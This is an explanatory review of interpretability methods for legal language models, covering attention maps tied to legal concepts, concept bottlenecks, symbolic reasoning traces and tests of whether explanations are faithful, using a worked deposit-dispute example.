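# Intrinsically interpretable legal language models: attention to legal concepts, symbolic reasoning traces and their faithfulness

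## What it means for a legal model to be interpretable in itself

A legal language model takes in legal text, such as a contract, a statute or the facts of a dispute, and produces a label, a predicted outcome or a written answer. Lawyers and courts usually need the grounds as well as the result. A judge gives reasons for a decision, and a losing party wants to know which fact or clause decided the case. Interpretability research studies how such a model gets from its input to its output.

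Most of that research studies finished models from outside. A smaller body of work builds models so that the parts people inspect are the parts that produce the answer. Researchers call this intrinsic (or inherent) interpretability. In law, some of these models show which legal concepts they gave weight to, and some pass the decision through a layer of named concepts. Others write out an argument in legal form, occasionally in a logic that a separate program can execute.

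### From text to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The vector initially represents the token alone, and the layers add context, so the hidden state for "deposit" can end up quite different in a sentence about a flat than in one about a river bed. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) searched three open models for traces of legal concepts. One of them, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers.

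Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head computes three vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and converts the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Then it mixes the values in those proportions:

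$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. In "the tenant has paid the rent", a head's weights at "rent" might be 0.6 for "paid", 0.3 for "tenant" and 0.1 for everything else (the numbers are invented). The head's contribution to the vector for "rent" then comes mostly from "paid", and later layers can use the fact that somebody has paid this rent.

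Attention heads differ in what they pick up. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) recounts that Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT, an earlier language model, that link a verb to its direct object and others that link a noun to its determiner, with over 75% accuracy on such relations. Other heads work together. In an "induction" circuit, two heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A before, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on code-writing models, performance collapses once too many of the key heads are removed. Attention therefore contributes to a model's performance, but it operates through many heads and layers at once, so a picture of one head shows only a small part of it.

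After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the score or logit of candidate $y$ is

$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $W_y$ is a vector of learned weights for that candidate. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose $h = (1, 2)$ and the question is whether a landlord must return a deposit now. If the weights for "Yes" are $(0.4, 0.8)$ and those for "No" are $(0.9, -0.2)$, the logits come to 2.0 and 0.5. Exponentiating and normalising, with only these two candidates in play, gives "Yes" a probability of $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.82. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text, until the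 answer is complete.

Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next in real text gets a higher probability. This objective rewards only prediction, so the entries of $h$ need not correspond to anything a lawyer would recognise. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues want to change the training.

Not every legal model generates text in this way. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao, Xu et al., 2025) traces a shift from small task-specific models to generative ones. Many of the older systems are BERT-style encoders, which process the whole text in both directions at once and pass the resulting hidden states to a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A classifier makes only one decision that needs explaining, whereas a generator makes hundreds of small choices, and the verdict may depend on any of them. Recent "reasoning" models also produce a text of intermediate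 steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) writes this as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and a context $C$ and produces the intermediate steps $T$ and an answer $A$.

### A deposit dispute

The following invented dispute, which later examples reuse, has all the parts of a legal decision that matter here. A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days of the end of a tenancy unless the tenant owes rent. The tenancy ended on 1 March, and it is now 15 April, 45 days later. The tenant has paid all the rent, and the landlord still has the deposit.

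- The facts are the dates, the payments and the landlord's keeping of the deposit.
- The rule is the sentence about 30 days.
- The elements are the conditions that the rule sets: a tenancy has ended, and more than 30 days have gone by since.
- The exception is unpaid rent, which would release the landlord from the deadline.
- The conclusion is that the landlord is late and must pay. The deadline passed on 31 March, and no exception applies.

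In semi-formal notation, the return is overdue if (days since the end > 30) and not (tenant owes rent). The case is deliberately easy, so that it is clear which changes should matter. The verdict should flip if the tenant owes a month's rent, or if today is 20 March, only 19 days after the end. It should stay the same if the tenant has a different name. Changing one thing and checking the verdict is a counterfactual test, and most of the serious evidence about these models comes from some version of it.

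Real disputes seldom reduce to one line of logic. CATO, an older symbolic system for arguing from precedent, lists 26 "factors" in trade secret law, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side without settling the matter. One factor is that a competitor could learn the information by taking the product apart, and another is that the defendant actually did so. These two factors are worded similarly but are legally distinct. For interpretability, legal concepts are the intermediate categories that lawyers use to reason from the raw facts to a conclusion, including factors, elements, exceptions and duties.

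### On the path or beside it

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc explanations by causal necessity. An explanation is intrinsic if the component it shows is part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing the component changes the output. It is post-hoc if a separate method computes it from an already trained model.

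Zhang and Ashley's work on trade secret factors is a clear example of post-hoc interpretability. They assembled 6,992 short machine-written passages that each express a target factor, plus 901 that express none, and ran them through three open models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each factor from the models' hidden states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the best probes scored between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model. Even a single feature, selected with a tool that breaks hidden states into sparser components, averaged about 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five features chosen at random.

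A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, with no language model involved, also came close to perfect, so the probes may be picking up the vocabulary of the passages rather than legal concepts inside the model. Even with better passages, the probes would not show that the language models use these concepts, because the models stayed fixed throughout and nothing used the probes' outputs. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a probe can be perfect even if the model ignores the concept entirely.

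Lying on the path to the prediction is a fairly low bar. Madsen and colleagues call it nativeness and make it the first of five conditions for inherent interpretability. The second, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. If an explanation credits the concept "30 days have passed" with 1.2 points of the logit for "Yes", then removing that concept should lower the logit by about 1.2. The observed change $\Delta\ell_y$ and the predicted change $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ must satisfy $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$ for some stated tolerance $\xi$. The third, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention, because its response to an unfamiliar kind of input is weak evidence of its normal behaviour. The last two conditions, which concern meaning, are that each label describes what its component encodes and that the labelled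 components together account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder shown. Even a model that meets all five is guaranteed to be interpretable only for particular questions about particular components.

When Gao and colleagues' test is applied to what a legal model might show its user, the results are less clear-cut than the word "intrinsic" suggests.

An attention map of the deposit case might highlight "45 days" and "paid". The weights behind the map are part of the model's computation, because the model uses them to mix its value vectors. But the displayed map is often an average over heads, which the model never computes with, or a selection from one layer. A large weight can also fall on a token whose value vector adds almost nothing. The map therefore still needs to be tested separately as evidence of what decided the case.

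A concept score is intrinsic if the model computes its answer from it. Suppose the model displays "tenant owes rent: 0.03". Raising that number to 0.97 will push the verdict towards the landlord if the answer depends on it, but will do nothing if a probe produced it. Many designs compute the answer from named concepts and from a side channel that carries whatever the concepts leave out. Gao and colleagues still count these as intrinsic, though the explanation matches the computation less closely. That seems lenient for legal use, because the tenant's name could affect the verdict through the side channel while every displayed concept looks proper.

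A written argument cannot have influenced the verdict if the model writes it afterwards, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. If the argument comes first, its tokens become input for the verdict, but the model can still ignore them and rely directly on the facts and the question. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests whether this happens in seven open models by running the same case under two different authorities, for example Article 8 and Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and measuring how much the verdict changes.

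A solver is a program that derives conclusions from formal rules, and of the four kinds of explanation, its proof has the best claim to being interpretable in itself. *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, says that handing the last inference to a deterministic solver ties the stated explanation to the decision. If "tenant owes rent" changes from false to true, the deposit verdict has to change. But the lease and the bank statements must first be translated into "tenant owes rent = false", usually by a language model. The proof covers only what happens after that translation, not how the translation was made.

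### Faithful, plausible, correct

An explanation can be good in different ways, which the literature has often conflated. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In law, a third criterion is legal correctness, which is whether the verdict and the stated grounds are right under the applicable rules.

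Suppose a model answers the deposit question with "Yes, because the tenancy ended 45 days ago, the limit is 30 days, and the tenant owes no rent." It still answers yes when we give the tenant two months of arrears, and again when we move the date back to 20 March. The model favours the tenant whenever the word "deposit" comes up, because tenants won nearly all the deposit cases in its training data. Its original explanation was plausible and legally correct but unfaithful, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the explanation alone.

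An explanation can also be faithful but absurd as law. Suppose a model displays the length of the tenant's letter as its main ground, and shortening the letter does flip the verdict. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, this explanation is far more useful than a plausible but unfaithful one. A plausible explanation can also be incorrect, since a fluent argument may rest on a 30-day limit that the legislature has since changed to 60. Wang and colleagues warn that reasoning models make this worse because their answers are more structured and coherent, so readers find it harder to spot the errors.

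Human ratings cannot show whether explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a person who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether users make better decisions with the explanations does not show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decides. In their legal example, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because a judge who sees it alongside a prediction of reoffending takes it for the model's real reasoning.

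Assessing a model's legal reasoning is a sensible way to find out whether its arguments are good as law, but it can't show whether those arguments produced the model's forecasts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), for example, has human annotators and other models assess GPT 5.4's reasoning in 30 recent cases of the European Court of Human Rights.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two further conclusions that apply directly to legal models. The first is that "inherently interpretable" is a claim, and a model described this way should face the same tests as any post-hoc method. Attention was considered inherently interpretable for some time before experiments cast doubt on it. The second is that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. It is more useful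 to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough to act on for a particular task and kind of case.

### How far the field has got

The parts of an intrinsically interpretable legal language model exist, but mostly in separate systems, and many were not designed for models that generate text. In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues categorized 40 papers on explainable language processing in law and found that most deal with classification and few with text generation. Attention weights were the main way for a model to explain its own individual decisions, though a substantial group of papers used predicted intermediate labels as inputs to the final decision. *Integrating Attention Mapping and Legal Prior Knowledge for Interpretable Legal Reasoning* (2025), a more recent attempt to align attention with prior legal knowledge, again builds on an encoder and has not been peer-reviewed.

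Generative systems have approached interpretability through written reasoning. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a family of legal models trained to recall statutes, match facts to provisions and write their output in a standard legal form. Its case-analysis stage rewards accuracy, which encourages right answers but leaves open whether the written steps lead to them. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) uses a language model once, to translate a legal text into a graph, and leaves the adjudication to a deterministic program. Few studies examine the inner workings of legal models, and *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) notes that little interpretability work covers any reasoning outside mathematics.

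Gao and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that most intrinsic designs had been evaluated only at small or moderate size, a long-standing objection to them. Steerling-8B, a general-purpose model from Guide Labs, weakens that objection. It has 8 billion parameters and a built-in module of named concepts. Madsen and colleagues, who developed it, report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the developer's own figures and cover only general benchmarks, so they give little evidence of how well the concepts would work on a legal document such as a lease.

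As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a generative legal model that combines attention to legal concepts with a symbolic reasoning trace, let alone one that has passed a test of faithfulness. Such a system may exist inside a company or under a different description. The published evidence covers these parts separately.

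## Attention maps tied to legal concepts

An attention map colours or links the words of a text according to the attention weights between them. To turn it into a map of legal concepts, someone decides which words express each concept and adds up the weight on those words. This doesn't require a new model, because the weights already exist. But it involves several choices that a reader can't identify from the finished map alone.

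### From weights to a picture

Suppose a generative model has read the deposit dispute and is about to write the word "liable". Greco and Tagarelli (2023), in *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models*, a survey of transformers in law, give the standard formula for each head's attention weights:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key vectors, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each (64 in the original transformer). The softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides each result by their sum, so row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives to each token $j$. A token that scores 0.47 higher than another gets 1.6 times its weight. In a generative model, each token can give weight only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called masking.

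A concept map then takes five steps.

1. Mark the tokens that express the concept. For "the deadline has passed", these might be the tokens of "45 days". Call this set $C$.
2. Read the weights from each head in each layer. Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, has 1,024 separate tables of weights for every text.
3. Compute the concept's share of the attention in each table:

$$s_{\ell,h}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in C} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in R} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}$$

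Here $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ is the head. The set $I$ contains the positions whose attention we examine, either a single word such as "liable" or the whole text. The set $R$ contains the tokens that remain in the count.

4. Combine the shares across heads and layers, for instance by averaging them, taking the largest, or picking one layer.
5. Display the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists two common formats: heat maps, which shade each word, and bipartite graphs, which draw lines between two copies of the text. Some newer methods first adjust the raw weights with information from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

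These are invented weights for one attention head at the word "liable", with and without the start token (an artificial token at the beginning of the text).

| Part of the text | Weight | Share without the start token |
|---|---|---|
| End of the tenancy | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 45 days | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Paid rent | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Start token | 0.40 | (excluded) |
| Elsewhere | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The model's computation is the same in both columns, but the share of the 45 days is 0.25 with the start token and $0.25/0.60 = 0.42$ without it. On a heat map, the phrase looks moderately important in the first case and clearly the most important in the second. If the person marking the concept decides that the end of the tenancy also belongs to "the deadline has passed", the concept's share rises to 0.40, or to 0.67 without the start token, again with no change in the model's computation.

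Excluding the start token makes sense because it has no legal content and many heads put a lot of weight on it. But exclusion can give a phrase a strong colour even when the head paid it little attention. A head that gives 0.97 to the start token, 0.02 to the 45 days and 0.01 to the rest takes almost nothing from the 45 days, yet the phrase's share rises to 0.67 after exclusion.

Averaging across heads has the opposite problem, because it can hide a high weight from a single head. If one head gives the phrase 0.42 and nine others give it 0.02, the mean is only 0.06. Showing every head's weights isn't practical either, since a lease of 10,000 tokens produces about 50 million weights per head, or some 51 billion across 1,024 heads. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* describes one way to narrow the search: treat each head's table of weights as an image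 and train a vision model to recognise recurring patterns. Removing heads identified by this method improved completion of Java code. Nobody appears to have tried this on a legal model.

A phrase's share of attention also means little without a baseline, such as the same phrase's share in another model. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 40 tokens gives a four-token phrase a share of 0.10 without favouring it. When we sum over the whole text, masking biases the result against phrases near the end, because few later words can attend to them.

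### What legal training did to attention

*Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024) examines whether a model trained on law gives more attention to the concepts that lawyers mark in a text. Ho compared Mistral 7B with two legal models that have the same architecture, SaulLM-7B-Base and SaulLM-7B-Instruct. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024, *SaulLM-7B*) made the base model by collecting 94 billion tokens of mostly English-language legal text, cleaning and deduplicating it to about 30 billion, and continuing Mistral's training on the result. They then made the Instruct model by training the base model to follow instructions, using 600,000 general examples and a set of machine-written conversations about legal documents.

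Ho used seven short texts, one for each of seven concepts. Six come from Indian statutes, and each contains one of the following: a condition, a defined term, an object of evidence, a permitted action, a prohibited action or a role. The seventh describes a theft from a parked van and contains the elements of the offence. Earlier researchers had marked which words expressed each concept. For every attention head, Ho computed the share of total attention that went to the marked words, leaving out the start token and punctuation, and subtracted Mistral's share from each legal model's share. This gives 1,024 changes for each concept in each legal model.

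Skewness and kurtosis describe how these changes are distributed across heads. Skewness is negative when the distribution has a long tail of heads whose attention to the concept fell, and positive when the long tail consists of heads whose attention rose. Kurtosis is high when a few heads changed far more than the rest.

| Concept | Skewness, Base | Skewness, Instruct | Kurtosis, Base | Kurtosis, Instruct |
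|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | −0.33 | +0.39 | 6.32 | 5.44 |
| Defined term | −1.69 | +0.27 | 14.05 | 10.02 |
| Evidence object | −1.65 | +0.60 | 9.74 | 7.24 |
| Permitted action | −0.84 | −0.16 | 7.37 | 4.08 |
| Prohibited action | +1.14 | +1.33 | 12.35 | 11.43 |
| Role | −0.88 | −0.08 | 6.85 | 6.80 |
| Fact elements | −0.77 | −0.23 | 5.55 | 5.06 |

Ho concludes that training on legal text often diverted attention away from the concepts and that instruction training softened the effect. The claim about instruction training looks right for these texts, since kurtosis fell for all seven concepts. But skewness alone can't show that attention moved away from a concept. If nine heads each gain 0.01 and one loses 0.05, the distribution is negatively skewed even though average attention to the concept has risen.

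The averages hardly changed. For four concepts (fact elements, evidence object, defined term and role), the mean change in a layer rarely fell outside the range from −0.01 to +0.01. A concept that had 10% of the attention before legal training would still have between 9% and 11% afterward. The condition and the two kinds of action gained slightly in the early layers and often lost attention in later ones. The evidence object also gained slightly in the early layers. An average over 32 heads can hide large changes that cancel out, and the high kurtosis suggests that at least a few heads changed a lot.

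Ho also looked at individual attention heads. One statute says that a retrenchment (a dismissal for redundancy) is illegal from the date on which "the notice of retrenchment was given to the workman". In Mistral, head 31 of layer 3 showed considerable attention to "notice" from "was", "given" and "to". The instruction-trained legal model suppressed this pattern. Ho suggests that the pattern may capture the legal idea that notice must be served on a person. A simpler explanation is that it reflects grammar, since "notice" is the subject of "was given" and heads that link verbs to their subjects or objects are common in language models without legal training.

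The legal model's attention changed for only fragments of the concept. It changed for "notice" and "of" but not for "ret", "rench" and "ment", the three pieces the model splits "retrenchment" into. In another head, the only part of "Adjudicating Authority" that received more attention was "jud". Ho takes this as evidence that the patterns from legal training do not match concepts as people define them, and mentions custom tokens for legal terms as a possible remedy.

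Expecting equal attention to every piece of a phrase would be too strict. The vector for "ment" can already contain information from all of "notice of retrenchment", so a head could pick up the concept from that fragment alone. Masking prevents the vector for "notice" from drawing on the words that follow it, but the statute has already mentioned retrenchment twice by then, so this vector may also contain something about retrenchment. Attention to fragments therefore doesn't settle whether a head has picked up the concept.

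The results are preliminary, as Ho says. The study uses one text per concept and one family of 7-billion-parameter models. It has no control phrases of similar length but no legal meaning, so we don't know whether attention to ordinary words shifted just as much. The models also answered no legal questions, so the measurements can't be connected to any verdict.

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a newer or larger legal model. Later studies of generative models in law have examined other parts of the models. Zhang and Ashley probed hidden states rather than attention weights. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* comes closer by searching for the individual neurons that most influence a model's output. In Olmo-3-1025-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these neurons cluster in the query and key components of attention,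 from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, so the weights probably matter to these models' legal answers. The result does not show which words receive the weight, and the influential neurons are in different places in different models.

### Giving each concept its own attention

Mistral's attention heads learned their patterns without any instruction about legal concepts. An alternative is to assign an attention mechanism to each concept before training, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2018) did for Chinese criminal cases in *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes*.

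They wanted to tell similar charges apart. In one of their examples, a man breaks into a dormitory and steals two phones, a wallet and a tablet, then attacks the victim when discovered. Most of the text describes a theft, but the violence makes it robbery. Three master's students in criminal law defined ten attributes that separate such pairs, including violence, death, physical injury, intention and a purpose of profit. For each of 149 charges, they recorded whether each attribute was present, absent or not applicable, which took less than ten hours in total.

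The model reads the facts with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order and produces a hidden state $h_j$ for each. Every attribute $i$ has a learned vector $u_i$, which plays the part of a query. The attention weight of word $j$ for attribute $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\tanh(W h_j)^{\top} u_i\right)}{\sum_t \exp\left(\tanh(W h_t)^{\top} u_i\right)}$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix that all the attributes share. The weighted sum $g_i = \sum_j a_{ij} h_j$ summarises the facts from the point of view of that attribute. From $g_i$ the model predicts whether the attribute is present. To predict the charge, it averages the ten summaries and joins this average to a general summary of the facts, $e$, that involves no attributes.

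On the smallest of three datasets, Hu and colleagues' model was 93.4% accurate, about the same as a plain LSTM (93.5%). Macro-F1, which counts every charge equally however rare, rose from 57.3 to 64.9, and the gain came from rare charges. For the 49 rarest charges, macro-F1 was 49.7, compared with 32.6 for an LSTM with a comparable number of features. When Hu and colleagues replaced the attention with an ordinary layer, macro-F1 dropped to 60.0, so attribute-specific attention improved the predictions.

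Its value as an explanation is less certain. In Hu and colleagues' case study, the model correctly predicts "physical injury: yes" and then the right charge, intentional injury, where the LSTM with a comparable number of features predicts affray. They treat the attribute as the reason for the charge, but the model computes the charge from the summaries $g_i$ and $e$, not from the "yes". Changing "yes" to "no" would leave the charge as it was, whereas it could change the charge in a concept bottleneck, where the decision must go through the concept scores. Any word can also affect the charge through the general summary $e$ without appearing on an attribute's map.

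The training labels are another reason for doubt, because each case inherited its attributes from its charge and nobody read the individual cases to check for violence or injury. The "violence" attention may therefore have learned to find words that are typical of violent charges, whether or not they describe violence. Hu and colleagues print one heat map and say that it captures relevant words, but they did not test this by deleting those words.

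Later designs shape attention more directly. *From Graph to Word Bag* (2024) describes a charge predictor with a bag of keywords and a separate set of attention weights for each charge. A supervisor component rewards high weights on the keywords for the right charge and masks out the others. The resulting map will tend to highlight good legal vocabulary, but this only confirms that training worked, because the designers chose the vocabulary.

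Some legal classifiers assign attention weights to possible outcomes rather than to words. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) compares one vector for the whole case with a learned prototype of each outcome, giving weights that add up to 1 across the outcomes. The developers found that this worked better than attention to individual tokens, which they considered redundant because their encoder, ModernBERT, had already mixed information across the text. The weights can show that a case resembles one outcome more than another, but they don't identify passages in the text.

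### Sentences as grounds for a statute

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) applies attention to whole sentences instead of words. Its model, AoS (Attention-over-Sentences), receives the facts of a case and predicts which statutes apply. A pretrained encoder turns each sentence of the facts and the text of each statute into vectors. The statute's vector supplies the query and the sentence vectors supply the keys, so the attention weights measure how well each sentence matches that statute. The model averages the sentence vectors using these weights and passes the result to a classifier, which decides whether the statute applies.

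In the deposit case, the query would come from the rule about returning a deposit within 30 days unless the tenant owes rent. Each statute has three attention heads, and AoS displays the sentence with the highest attention weight from each. It might show "The tenancy ended on 1 March", "It is now 15 April" and "The tenant has paid all the rent", or just one of these if it has the highest weight in all three heads.

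This design avoids some problems with token maps. The encoder processes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains nothing from its neighbours, and the weight on that vector applies to that sentence alone. The model also has no general summary of the case that could bypass the attention. A high weight still doesn't guarantee that a sentence influences the output, because the classifier may not use most of the information in its vector.

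Pawar and colleagues trained AoS on two collections, one of Indian court cases and 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code, and the other of European Court of Human Rights cases and ten articles of the Convention. Macro-F1 was 0.355 on the Indian cases and 0.763 on the European ones. When they replaced the vectors for the statutes' text with random ones, the scores fell to 0.322 and 0.692, so the wording of the law made some difference.

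They also noticed that many case descriptions name the sections the model is supposed to predict, so they masked every number in the text to keep the model from copying the answer. They argue that dates and sums of money seldom matter for this task. That may be true of theft and torture, but in the deposit dispute, masking would remove the 45 days.

Pawar and colleagues tested whether the displayed sentences mattered to the prediction. They deleted the sentences and counted how often the model stopped predicting the statute, which they call the necessity factor. Then they gave the model only those sentences and counted how often it still predicted the statute, which they call the sufficiency factor.

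| Cases | Predictions tested | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | 59,087 | 0.430 | 0.709 |
| European Court of Human Rights | 1,657 | 0.122 | 0.902 |

For the European cases, the sentences shown were usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary. The model reached the same result without them in 1,455 of 1,657 predictions. Pawar and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because long case descriptions are repetitive. If ten sentences describe a beating, deleting three leaves seven. A lawyer would still be mistaken to read those three as the only grounds for the prediction, since the model had many others.

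The experiment lacks a control using randomly chosen sentences. If deleting three random sentences also changed 10% of the European predictions, a necessity of 12.2% would mean very little. Random sentences might score well on sufficiency too. During training, a statute that applied counted three times as heavily as one that did not, which may make the model more likely to predict a statute on weak evidence. The figures are consistent with the displayed sentences being useful evidence, but without the control we can't tell how much better they are than random ones.

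### Attention that the designer fills in

E-LRAF, a model that Conghao Huang presents in *Integrating Attention Mapping and Legal Prior Knowledge for Interpretable Legal Reasoning*, goes furthest in shaping the map. It combines the attention weights $A$ of a transformer encoder with a matrix $P$ of legal priors, which encodes how provisions depend on one another and which facts correspond to which legal elements:

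$$A' = \lambda A + (1-\lambda) P$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the model uses only the prior, to 1, where it uses only its own attention.

Take one row of the matrix and three parts of the deposit case: the word "deposit", the paid rent and the 45 days. Suppose the model's own weights are $A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, so it attends mainly to "deposit". The designer thinks that the time limit should matter most and sets $P = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$,

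$$A' = 0.5\,(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.5\,(0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.40, 0.15, 0.45)$$

The peak has moved from "deposit" to the 45 days, where the designer put it. With these numbers, this happens whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.54. Someone who sees only the final map would think the model had discovered that the time limit matters, but the model's own attention gave that part of the text the lowest weight of the three.

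The map could still be faithful. If the model uses $A'$ to weight its value vectors, the prior changes the computation, and the 45 days contribute more to the answer than they otherwise would. Huang's text describes the design this way, but no equation shows $A'$ entering the layer outputs from which the model predicts its label. $A'$ does appear in the formula for the heat map, and if it affects only the map, the map does not show the attention weights the model used for its prediction.

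In this unreviewed preprint, Huang reports an accuracy of 0.895 for the classifier, compared with 0.878 for BERT and 0.871 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The experiments vary batch size, noise, class balance and input length, but none removes $P$, so the 1.7-point advantage over BERT could come from the prior or from some other difference between the models. Huang claims a significant improvement in interpretability but gives no measure of it, no example of a map and no test of faithfulness. An obvious test would be to move the peak of $P$ to an irrelevant sentence and see whether the predictions get worse.

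The data are also hard to identify. Huang says they come from the "Case Classification subset" of LexGLUE, a collection of legal language tasks, but none of the seven datasets listed in *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) has this name. The closest is probably SCOTUS, which sorts US Supreme Court opinions into 14 issue areas. It has 7,800 opinions, while the preprint describes tens of thousands of cases, including contract disputes and administrative reviews. Huang may have renamed or combined some tasks, but as it stands nobody could reproduce the result or compare it with other LexGLUE scores.

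### When the weights are out of reach

All these maps require access to a model's internal weights. Ho could study SaulLM because its developers released it under an open licence. A law firm that uses a closed model through a commercial interface receives text and sometimes token probabilities, but not the queries, keys or attention weights. It therefore cannot build a concept map of the model or check one that the provider supplies.

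The other method Pawar and colleagues tried was to ask the model to explain itself. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, and GPT-4o mini, a closed one. They shortened each case to at most 25 sentences, used AoS to select the three or five most probable statutes, and asked the language model about each statute separately. In the prompt, they asked for a yes or no, followed by an explanation of at most two sentences. In a longer version, they told the model to first list what the case and the statute have in common.

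With the longer prompt, GPT-4o mini's macro-F1 on the European cases was 0.624, compared with 0.763 for AoS, which had the advantage of training on such cases. Raters scored the two language models' explanations on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average scores ranged from 1.71 to 1.95. The raters, who were co-authors of the paper, saw only explanations of correct predictions. They gave the same score 83.7% of the time, but the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31, partly because nearly all the scores were 2.

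One explanation that scored 0 supported a correct prediction that several people had acted with a common intention, but it named four of the victim's relatives as the attackers. Pawar and colleagues did not repeat their deletion test on the prompted explanations, so the ratings measure how convincing and accurate the explanations are, not whether they influenced the answer. In both versions of the prompt, the model writes "yes" or "no" before the explanation.

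## Whether highlighted words show what the model relied on

Someone who sees "45 days" highlighted in the deposit case will assume the model relied on it. Since 2019, researchers have tested this assumption by changing attention weights, deleting highlighted text and comparing the highlights with the grounds lawyers and courts give.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that process a text with an LSTM and then combine the LSTM's hidden states in a single attention layer just before the prediction. The models classified film reviews, news and hospital records, answered questions, and predicted whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also score high on other measures of importance, and changing the weights should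 change the prediction.

They used two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out is how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They compared the word rankings from attention and these two measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. On a large set of film reviews, attention agreed only weakly with the gradients (0.37) and with leave-one-out (about 0.30). On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the τ between attention and the gradients was only about 0.1. The gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other noticeably better.

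To test whether different weights change the prediction, they searched for the most different weights that leave it almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha),\hat y(\tilde\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between the original weights $\alpha$ and the alternative weights $\tilde\alpha$. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the output probabilities, so moving from 0.90 "Yes" and 0.10 "No" to 0.88 and 0.12 gives a TVD of 0.02. In one negative film review, the model put most weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative. The score was still 0.01 with alternative weights that highlighted "was". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

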